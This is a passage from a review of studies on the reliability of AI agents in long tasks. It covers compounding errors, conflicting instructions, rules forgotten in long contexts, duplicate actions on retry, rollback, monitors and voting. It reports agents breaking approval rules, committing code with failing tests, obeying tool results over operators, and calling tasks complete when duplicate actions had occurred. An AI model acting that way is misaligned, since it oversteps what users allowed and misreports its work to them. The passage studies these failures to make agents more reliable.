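But a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If agents passed 90% of the steps in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half, and no step affected any other, they would pass 82% of steps after a success and 18% after a failure. The figures from Multi-step SWE also combine strong and weak models, which would widen the gap.

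Later requests may also be harder. In one task, agents write a program that processes Ethereum transactions and then update it through 14 versions of the network's rules. Between 13 and 16 of the 36 runs passed each of the first seven steps, but only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which introduced new kinds of transaction and cryptographic functions. Separating difficulty from the effects of earlier mistakes would require also running each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

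Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *ChainSWE* for 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long. They tested each agent on the project's correct code and on code the agent had produced itself. On its own code, the agent either started a new conversation for each bug or kept the old one. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 fixed the bug at each position.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
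|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Own code, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Own code, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The later bugs were no harder than the first when the agent started from correct code, so difficulty can't explain the decline. A growing conversation can't explain it either, because the decline was steep even when each bug started in a new conversation. Keeping the conversation helped GPT-5.5 somewhat but made almost no difference on average across the seven models (36.9% compared with 36.5%). The remaining explanation is the state of the code when the agent starts on each bug.

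The size of the drop is less certain. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, starting each time from correct code, had fixed more than half of the bugs, and this favours the correct-code condition. The correct code also came with the tests for the earlier bugs, which may have helped the agent.

Code can be a poor starting point because it contains errors, or because it works but is badly organised and hard to extend. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separate these explanations. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from real Python projects and ran the second and third tasks twice, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's. Every task began in a new session. They tested five coding systems with two models each.

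The table groups the later tasks by whether the agent's own code still passed the tests for earlier tasks when the new task began. The percentages show how often the agent completed the new task and its final code passed all the earlier tests.

| Agent's code at the start | Number of tasks | From developers' code | From agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
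| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The agent's code was a worse starting point only when it already failed an earlier test. Part of that loss is automatic, because an agent that doesn't repair the old failure can't get credit. But agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often in those cases, so the old errors interfered with the new work. When the code passed the earlier tests, the difference between the two starting points was small enough to be due to chance.

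In 28% of the cases that began with a failing test, the agent had made no valid change in the previous task. In another case, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting a program's input into lines, then reused it in the next task. The same agent completed that next task when it started from the developers' code instead.

The study also shows how often agents break working features. When Claude Code with the model GPT-5.6 Luna started from the developers' code, which passed all the earlier tests, it completed 55.0% of the new tasks, but only 41.0% without breaking an earlier test. About a quarter of its otherwise successful changes therefore broke something that had worked.

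For these short sequences, the evidence points to unrepaired failures rather than length, difficulty or poor organisation. But each sequence had only three tasks, the developers' own changes were small (a median of 17 lines), and poor organisation may take longer to cause problems. The services in StaminaBench grew to about 6,000 lines, and some tasks in Multi-step SWE have 15 steps, but neither benchmark compares an agent's code with correct code at the same point. Pan and colleagues can therefore rule out a large harmful effect from poorly organised code after one or two changes, but not after dozens.

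## Instructions that contradict each other

In most of the tests so far, a new request either added to the earlier ones or replaced them. When instructions conflict, the right response depends on who gave each one and whether any action could satisfy both. The table shows three cases from the office task.

| Conflict | Example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised revision | The manager moves the training day from 14 to 15 May. | Switches to the new date and redoes whatever depended on the old one |
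| Different authority | Company rules require finance approval for orders above €400, but the manager writes, "Don't wait for finance." | Follows the company rule and tells the manager |
| True contradiction | The manager wants lunch for 24 people for at most €400, but the cheapest lunch costs €20. | Asks which requirement to relax before ordering |

The goal revisions in SWE-Shift and the changes of mind that Tack and colleagues tested are authorised. But a later message revises an earlier instruction only if its sender has the authority to change that instruction, so the manager can move the date but can't cancel the finance rule.

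A contradiction may also be hard to see at the start. In the last example, the agent discovers it only at step 8, when it multiplies 24 by €20 and gets €480. The agent can still book the room while it waits for an answer about lunch.

### The priority order

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, but they can override many defaults. For example, the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, despite a default policy against abuse.

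The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec places a root level above the system, developer and user levels, according to *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, models should by default ignore instructions in untrusted data. When two instructions have the same level, an explicit one outranks an implicit one, and if that leaves a tie, the later one outranks the earlier one. An agent should therefore use the prices on a caterer's website but ignore a sentence there that tells it to book a bigger room.

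Preferring later instructions works well when the manager changes the date in a second message. It works less well when one message contains two incompatible requests. The manager may not have noticed the conflict, so following the second request might not give them what they want.

### Noticing a conflict and telling the user

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested in *ConInstruct* whether models notice such conflicts and whether they mention them. They wrote 100 detailed requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, then added requirements that contradicted existing ones. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

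When the researchers asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. F1 combines the share of real conflicts a model finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are real. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%.

The same models often didn't mention the conflicts when they only had to carry out the request. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving them itself in 9%. This gap doesn't prove that the models detected the conflicts without reporting them, since they may check for conflicts only when asked.

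A prompt telling models to check for conflicts and ask about them had a large effect, but it also made them ask when nothing was wrong.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, ordinary prompt | Asked about a real conflict, special prompt | Asked needlessly, special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

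An agent that asked unnecessary questions this often would be of little use on a long task. But these rates come from single written replies by older models, so they may not apply to current agents.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios, some of which required the model to call a tool or write a file. Up to five sources gave incompatible instructions: the operator (the business running the agent), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one scenario, each source required a different style for the names in a data file. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result, which should have had the least authority.

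Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% mentioned the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for fixed keywords, so they may have missed some mentions. The figure also leaves out replies in which the model took no action, so it doesn't measure how often models stopped to ask for clarification.

### Which instruction models follow

Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied where it appeared. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The table shows how the three model families handled conflicts across messages. Each range covers models of different sizes and, for Qwen, runs with thinking on and off.

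| Instruction followed | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's, sent first, over a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Later of two from the user, a tool or a note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |

The Qwen models mostly followed the later instruction, even when it contradicted the operator. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on its priority order, which may explain why they followed the operator more often. They also sometimes took no action. Counting those replies, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator in 51% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 35%.

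In tool and file tasks, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the official system or developer message than when the same text came first in a user message labelled as the operator's policy, even though the official message ranks higher. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The official message also contained the tool descriptions, and their position may have caused some of the difference.

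He and colleagues found the opposite order effect within a single message, where models were more likely to satisfy the later of two conflicting requirements. They tested different models and put the requirements inside a long writing request, whereas Laddha and colleagues used short, separate lines. Neither group tested the other's setup, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

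Stating the ranking explicitly helps some models. When every instruction carried a priority number, Qwen3.5-122B followed the higher-priority one in 76% of its decided replies with thinking off and 95% with it on. More levels make the task harder. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used up to 12 levels in 853 coding and instruction-following tasks, and frontier models reached only about 40% accuracy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found uneven results among leading models across 2,688 scenarios in which a user contradicted the system message or a tool result contradicted the user.

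The trials by Laddha and colleagues had at most six tool turns, so they show which instruction a model follows in a short exchange but not what happens when a contradiction appears after hundreds of steps.

### When a rule blocks the task

A standing rule can conflict with the task itself. *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a small experiment on this, based on the 2025 workshop paper *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Principles*. An agent had to reach a green square on a 6×6 grid under one of three rules:

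- Never step on a red square.
- Never pick up a blue key.
- Always pick up the yellow ball before opening a door.

The prompt described each rule as absolute and more important than any other task. Each rule had two layouts in which the agent could reach the goal without breaking the rule and two in which it couldn't. The prompt allowed the agent to end its turn if it found the task impossible, so it could always obey the rule. Six models ran every layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it.

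OpenAI's o4-mini never broke a rule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking obeyed in 96.7% of runs. Llama 4 Scout obeyed in 75% and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick in 68.3%. According to the post, Maverick may have broken the rules more often because it was better at picking up objects, including the forbidden key. The high scores for the key and ball rules therefore partly reflect incompetence, since an agent that can't pick up a key can't break a rule against doing so.

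The rules also made tasks harder even when agents could complete them without breaking any. In a layout with a simple detour around the red squares, average success fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it. Some agents may have given up too early, since they were allowed to stop, but the post doesn't report how often that happened. The experiment used small models and simple grids, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents break rules in practical work.

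A reader's comment on the post describes a similar problem in real programming. The reader repeatedly told Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 not to commit code (save it as a finished change) until every test passed, but in one case the agent had cut the failing tests from 84 to 22 and decided to commit anyway. The agents mostly stopped doing this after the reader had them add steps to their to-do lists whenever a test failed. This is only one user's account, but it shows how partial progress can lead an agent to treat a strict rule as nearly satisfied.

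### Early rules in long runs

An agent may also break a rule because the user gave it long ago. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents deleted emails without approval after compaction, usually when the summary had left out the rule requiring approval. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task but may leave out information needed to do it correctly.

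Longer histories make this loss more likely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries of tool-using sessions kept up to about 90% of the inserted rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer at 100,000. Marking rules as important increased the share retained by one summariser from 24% to 38%.

Agents can also overlook a rule that is still in their context. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 103 scenarios involving email, files, finance and other tools. The user gives the agent a task with a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting emails, then talks about other things and later asks the agent to resume. The history between the two requests is either short or about 6,000 tokens long, spread over 56 to 160 turns. When asking the agent to resume, the user either repeats the rule or leaves it only in the history.

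The table shows how often the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

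The agents may have broken the rule because they took the new request as permission to proceed without it. But GPT-5.5 broke the rule in only 1% of cases when the user left it out after a short history, so the length of the conversation must have mattered too. Since 6,000 tokens is a small fraction of these models' context windows, agents can stop following a rule long before compaction removes it.

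An agent that resumes the task ten times, with a constant 12.4% risk each time, would have about a 73% chance of breaking the rule at least once. But the experiment tested only one resumption per run, and that chance would be lower if a few difficult scenarios caused most of the violations.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models stop following prohibitions while continuing to meet positive requirements. In the experiment, a model read eight formatting rules in a file and then investigated a simulated website fault. Between turn 5 and turn 25, it had to write a long report. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed six of the rules in that report.

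| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 100% |

Most of the decline comes from the bans on bullet points and code blocks, both of which are natural to use in a technical report. Models followed the other prohibitions well, and Gemma 4 followed all eight rules almost perfectly at every length. Models could also fail to follow positive requirements. Qwen 3.5 ended its report with a required marker in only 47% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general difference between prohibitions and requirements.

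Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of text competing for the model's attention. The experiment can't distinguish this from self-conditioning, because a model that has used bullet points in earlier replies also has those violations in its context.

The table from Shen and colleagues suggests that repeating the relevant rule when an agent resumes a task helps. They also built a system that saves safety rules, adds the relevant ones to later requests and checks each action before it runs. With this system, GPT-5.5's violation rate fell from 12.4% to zero, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. For Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules without checking actions reduced violations from 31.1% to 4.3%. The system still has to recognise that an old rule applies to a new request, and each scenario tested had a clear rule and a matching task.

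## Retrying, undoing and checking

### Retrying without acting twice

Repeating a failed call is the simplest repair, and it often works when the fault is temporary. It is riskier when the call changes something. Suppose the office agent orders 24 lunches and the caterer's website times out. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the order never arrived or the caterer accepted it and only the confirmation got lost. If it orders again, 48 lunches may arrive, but if it doesn't, there may be none.

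An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a booking's date to 14 May is idempotent, but charging a card €480 is not. A payment service can make the charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the first charge. If another request arrives with the same key, it returns the result of the first charge without charging the card again. If the retry has a new key, the service charges the card a second time.

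In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents repeat an action by accident. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and kept a hidden list of everything that took effect. The study covers 25,930 runs, nine models and 12 kinds of fault. The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate in the main experiment, where every task required each action to happen exactly once.

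| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. This works when the action went through and only the reply is missing. But if the original request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, so the agent sends a second request and both arrive.

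Li proves that lookups can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Until a delayed request takes effect, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had vanished. An agent that always finishes the job when a request vanishes must eventually send it again, so it will also resend a delayed request if the delay is long enough. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved it in only 84%.

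Idempotency keys worked better. When Li made every service accept them, agents attached a key in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying.

Many programs silently retry a failed request up to three times. Adding this behaviour cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the software had already repeated the action before the model saw an error. Users would rarely have learned about duplicates from the agents, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate in the main experiment.

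### Finding out what happened

An agent that avoids repeating an action may still not know whether the action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separates these two problems. Xu saved 96 model responses from 24 test cases and replayed the same requested actions through different versions of the software that carries them out. The full version combines five protections:

- It rejects actions that lack valid authorisation.
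- It writes each action to a permanent log, called a ledger, before sending it.
- It attaches an idempotency key, which the receiving service checks.
- After a crash, it asks the service whether the action took effect, a step called reconciliation.
- It seals its records so that later changes are detectable.

Xu compared this version with three simpler ones and with three that each lacked one part. The trials covered ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after an action, lost replies, repeated requests and errors in writing the log. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the counts below were the same on both.

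In 200 trials with a repeated request or a crash just after the action, the full version never repeated an effect, while each simpler version repeated one in 117 trials. Removing reconciliation caused no repeats, but the software could not determine whether the action had happened in any of the 100 trials with a crash after the action. Removing the ledger and its related functions left all 170 effects in the relevant trials without a record of completion and reduced successful recoveries from 300 to 200 out of 300.

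The result for reconciliation depends partly on the fact that Xu's software reports unfinished actions as ambiguous and does not resend them. Li shows that resending an action with the same key until a reply arrives also resolves the ambiguity, provided that the service returns the original result. Reconciliation is therefore one way to recover, and is especially useful when the service can report what happened but doesn't accept keys.

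The full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It still handled 42 per second on the Linux machine, far more than a single agent is likely to need, so the slowdown matters mainly for systems that serve many agents. A more serious problem was that when the software failed to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action as complete without that evidence.

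The evidence is narrower than the number of trials makes it look, because all the trials reuse the same 24 cases and one simulated service. The count of repeated effects also includes harmless ones. In a follow-up with lost and delayed replies, each simpler version repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, but 34 of those were ticket updates, and repeating an update can leave the ticket as it was after the first one.

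### Going back to a saved state

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its conversation and sometimes its files. If the run goes wrong, the harness can roll back to the checkpoint by restoring that copy, and the agent continues from there. A rollback removes mistakes made after the checkpoint from the agent's record, but it doesn't reverse actions that took effect elsewhere, such as placing a lunch order or sending a payment.

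Restoring a checkpoint can cause a second payment, because the agent loses its record of the first. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. The money went out twice in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint from before the transfer, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. Ordinary programs send an identical request when they retry, but the model wrote a new reference number, so the bank treated the transfer as new.

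The harness can create the key instead of the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity and the action's type, contents and time window. The key will change if the model words an email differently on the second attempt, or if the retry happens in a later time window. A safer design would save the key outside the checkpoint, together with the purpose of the action.

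Undoing a change to an outside system takes another action, such as a refund or a cancellation, which engineers call a compensating action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends specifying one in advance for every action that changes an outside system. Some actions, such as sending an email, have none. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's change may also disturb work that another has built on it. In research on agents with lasting memory, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

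Rollback also fails when the saved state already contains the problem. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same error again. These agents rarely changed anything outside their own workspace, so rollback would probably help less often with agents that place orders and send messages.

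For each run, the study also listed the controls that could have both detected the error and reached the state it had corrupted. A run could have several such controls.

| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the agent left unused | 74% |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal and its limits at the start | 67% |
| Check against the environment | Looks up whether a belief is true before the agent acts on it | 43% |
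| Stopping rule | Ends a run that is making no progress | 40% |
| Source tracking | Stores where each fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | Has a person inspect the work | 33% |
| Tests | Compare the output with known requirements | 21% |
| Checkpoint | Saves a state to return to | 1% |

The 1% for checkpoints looks inconsistent with the 35 runs that a restore would have saved. This is probably because a checkpoint doesn't detect errors, so another control has to find the error and choose the point to return to. All these figures come from a language model's judgements of the finished runs, and nobody has rerun the tasks with the controls in place.

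### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Kaynar and colleagues did test a judge of this kind on their tasks with broken tools. Their monitor is a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) combined with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the model reviews the run after every step and can give the agent advice up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks:

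1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool results. It rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new version.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, a program calculates it again from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match. This happens before grounding can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
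4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

A rejected agent gets one chance to revise its answer, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a correct run.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents gained most, with Llama-3.1-70B rising from 33% to 55% correct and Llama-3.1-8B from 19% to 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often but also gave 5.7 points fewer correct answers. Without the drift check, the overall figures were 54.7% correct and 13.4% fabricated. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checks on the answer and how much from a stronger model's advice along the way.

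In an early version, a language model judged whether each final answer was fabricated. Its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The model had no correct answer to compare with, so it couldn't verify its judgments. Code can at least check whether a number appears in the tool results or follows from them.

The monitor helped least with missing data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It was never triggered in 224 of the 324 runs planned with this fault, because it activates only after a visible error and a shortened result doesn't produce one. The checks on the answer can miss the problem too. If an agent correctly adds up half of a company's revenue, recomputing the total from the same half gives the same number.

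### Correcting an agent during a run

A check at the end comes too late if an agent has already spent an hour in a loop or edited the wrong files. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to correct its coding agents while they work. The researchers identified types of problems in runs that programmers had marked "Dislike", then used a language model to look for them in nearly 43,000 ordinary runs.

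| Misbehaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Not following the user's instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeatedly calling tools incorrectly or ignoring their errors | 14.0% |
| Making changes the user hadn't requested | 6.6% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs compared with 18.7%), but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% compared with 2.2%).

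Wink checks the run every few steps while the agent keeps working. If it detects a problem, it adds a message that the user doesn't see, such as an instruction to stop rereading an unchanged file or to run a setup script before the tests. Agents recovered in 90.93% of 5,194 runs where Wink intervened once, and in 79.07% of 5,360 runs where it intervened several times.

A run counted as recovered if the agent made progress and didn't repeat the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps, whether or not it finished the task, so these rates don't measure how many tasks Wink rescued. A language model judged whether each run had recovered, and in a small manual check about 14% of the recoveries it reported were wrong. The evaluation also had no comparison group, and some agents had already corrected themselves by the time the advice arrived.

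Two controlled comparisons found smaller effects. When Wink only monitored agents, it found misbehaviour in 18.6% of inspections, compared with 15.1% when it also gave advice. Nanda and colleagues then switched Wink on for half of Meta's live traffic for 15 days. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. These averages include sessions with no misbehaviour, so the benefit to agents that needed help was probably larger.

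The most common reason that sampled runs did not recover was that the agent ignored the advice (37%). In another 22% the agent stopped too early, and in 19% a tool or the programming environment had broken, which advice could not fix.

### Tiny steps and repeated votes

Voting is meant to stop a mistake before it enters the run. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

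Their system makes a new model call for each move. The prompt contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so a long record of mistakes can't build up. The system samples answers until one has three more votes than any other, applies that move, and passes the new position to the next call.

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, got 0.22% of single moves wrong in a preliminary test. Without voting, that would mean about 2,300 mistakes in the full puzzle. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is then

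1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.9978, the fraction (1 − p)/p is about 0.0022. Its cube is about 0.00000001, so with a lead of three votes, roughly one move in 93 million is wrong.

| Lead required | Expected wrong moves in the puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 2,307 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 votes | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 4 votes | 0.00002 | Over 99.99% |

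The system completed the puzzle without an error. The formula implies about 3.2 million valid answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projected a cost of about $3,500. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. On the same assumptions, a lead of four votes would give a billion-step task a 98% chance of success.

The steps have to be small, though, because voters must agree on the whole answer. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, few answers would be entirely correct, and by the paper's formulas the expected cost would be about six times as high. With 10,000 moves per call, the cost would be more than two billion times as high.

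The assumption that votes are independent can also fail. One move took 18 rounds of voting, which would almost never happen if every move had the same error rate. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared mistakes by discarding badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, since about 10% of answers past roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong, and one such step could ruin a million-step run. If 40% of votes are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of a correct result to 23%.

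This method therefore suits only tasks that someone already knows how to divide into small steps, each needing only a short description of the current state. The right answer must also be the most common one, and software must be able to tell when two answers match. This last condition excludes a lot of programming, where correct solutions can look different. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples added only 2 percentage points on a set of programming problems and half a point on a test of tool calls. If a step changes an outside system, the voters must propose the action without carrying it out, so that the harness can perform the winning action once.

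The Towers of Hanoi meets all these conditions, but a short conventional program can also solve it. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the method as a way to execute a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues also had models vote on how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising early results. However, most office work and software development doesn't come already divided into steps.

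### Costs and remaining failures

| Method | Main cost | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with an idempotency key | The service has to support keys | The first request has no key, or the retry has a new one |
| Ledger and reconciliation | About a seventh of the throughput in Xu's test | Actions stay unresolved if the software can't save its evidence |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Storage and repeated work | Outside effects remain, and the agent may repeat a bad plan |
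| Compensating action | Someone has to define one for every action | Some effects are irreversible |
| Monitor with checks on the answer | 6.4 extra model calls in a run of about 11 steps | Answers based on incomplete data look well supported |
| Correction during the run | Regular calls to a second model | The agent ignores the advice, or the tool itself is broken |
| Voting on every step | At least three model calls per step | Voters share a mistake, or nobody knows how to split the task |

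The costs come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods, and none of these studies tests all the methods together. Many of them fix different problems and could be combined. In the office task, a key would prevent a duplicate lunch order if the confirmation was lost and the agent retried, a ledger would let the agent find the order after a crash, and a recalculation would catch a mistake in the cost.

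None of that helps if the sign-up sheet always returns only 12 of its 24 names. An agent that retries or goes back to a checkpoint reads the same rows again. The number 12 passes the monitor's check because it matches the tool result, and voters that all see the same sheet agree on it. The agent would still need a reason to check another source before ordering.

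## How far test results carry over to agents in use

Suppose the office agent completes 90% of its runs in a stress test, and the manager wants to know how often it will order the wrong number of lunches over the next year. The 90% figure helps predict this only if the test measured what its designers intended and used tasks, faults and software similar to those in the office.

### What a fault-injection score counts

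A fault can test an agent only if it takes effect and reaches the agent. SSCBench does well on this point. Across its four types of fault, the fault fired in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. One type blocks a flight change while the airline's tool still reports success. SSCBench also injected a fault only if the same agent had already solved the task without it, which removes many failures that would have happened anyway.

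Even then, the result can be ambiguous, because an agent that tells a customer the flight has changed may have ignored contrary evidence or never seen any. He and colleagues therefore recorded when each agent first used the false information and when it first received evidence against it. The table combines their results for the blocked flight change across five agents.

| When the contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Runs in which the agent relied on the false report |
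|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |
| Total | 141 | 101 (72%) |

The 72% is a fair measure of how often the false report spread into the agent's work, but a poor measure of how often agents disregard contrary evidence, because most of them hadn't received any in time. The two problems also need different fixes. A harness that automatically looks up the reservation after every change could help in the 84 runs where the evidence arrived late or not at all, but not in the 17 where the agent already had it.

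The agents differed so much in what they looked up that their scores are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence against the false report in time in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of its 30. DeepSeek relied on the false report every time, but since it never saw the contrary evidence in time, we can't tell how it would have treated it. When the researchers removed a cue in the interface that encouraged agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and reliance on the false report rose from 76 runs to all 115. A company whose booking tool lacks such a cue could get much worse results from the same agent.

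"Recovery" can also mean different things. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end, but it had not necessarily changed the flight. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error, later retracted it, and repaired its effects.

### Looking beyond the average

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable. It divides reliability into four parts, and an average success rate leaves out most of what they cover. Consistency is whether repeated runs agree, robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change, predictability is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety depends on how bad the failures are.

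*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines consistency and robustness in one function, R(k, ε, λ). The function gives the average pass^k (the chance that k runs all succeed) when the tester rewords requests to degree ε and makes tools fail at level λ. At ε = 0.1, the rewording swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At 0.2, it also adds irrelevant details and corrections. Varying ε and λ can reveal that two agents with the same average have different weaknesses, one to unusual phrasing and the other to broken tools.

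The experiment used only 20 tasks, two runs per condition and two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording. The evidence comparing fault types is much weaker. Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses calls after receiving too many, did the most damage. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 96.25% with a mix of faults, but with 80 runs of each kind, the difference is two runs. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70% to 80% in production when a benchmark reports 90%, but the experiment has no production data to support this.

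Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, add task length. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times each with two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. They propose four measures:

- The reliability decay curve plots pass^k against task length.
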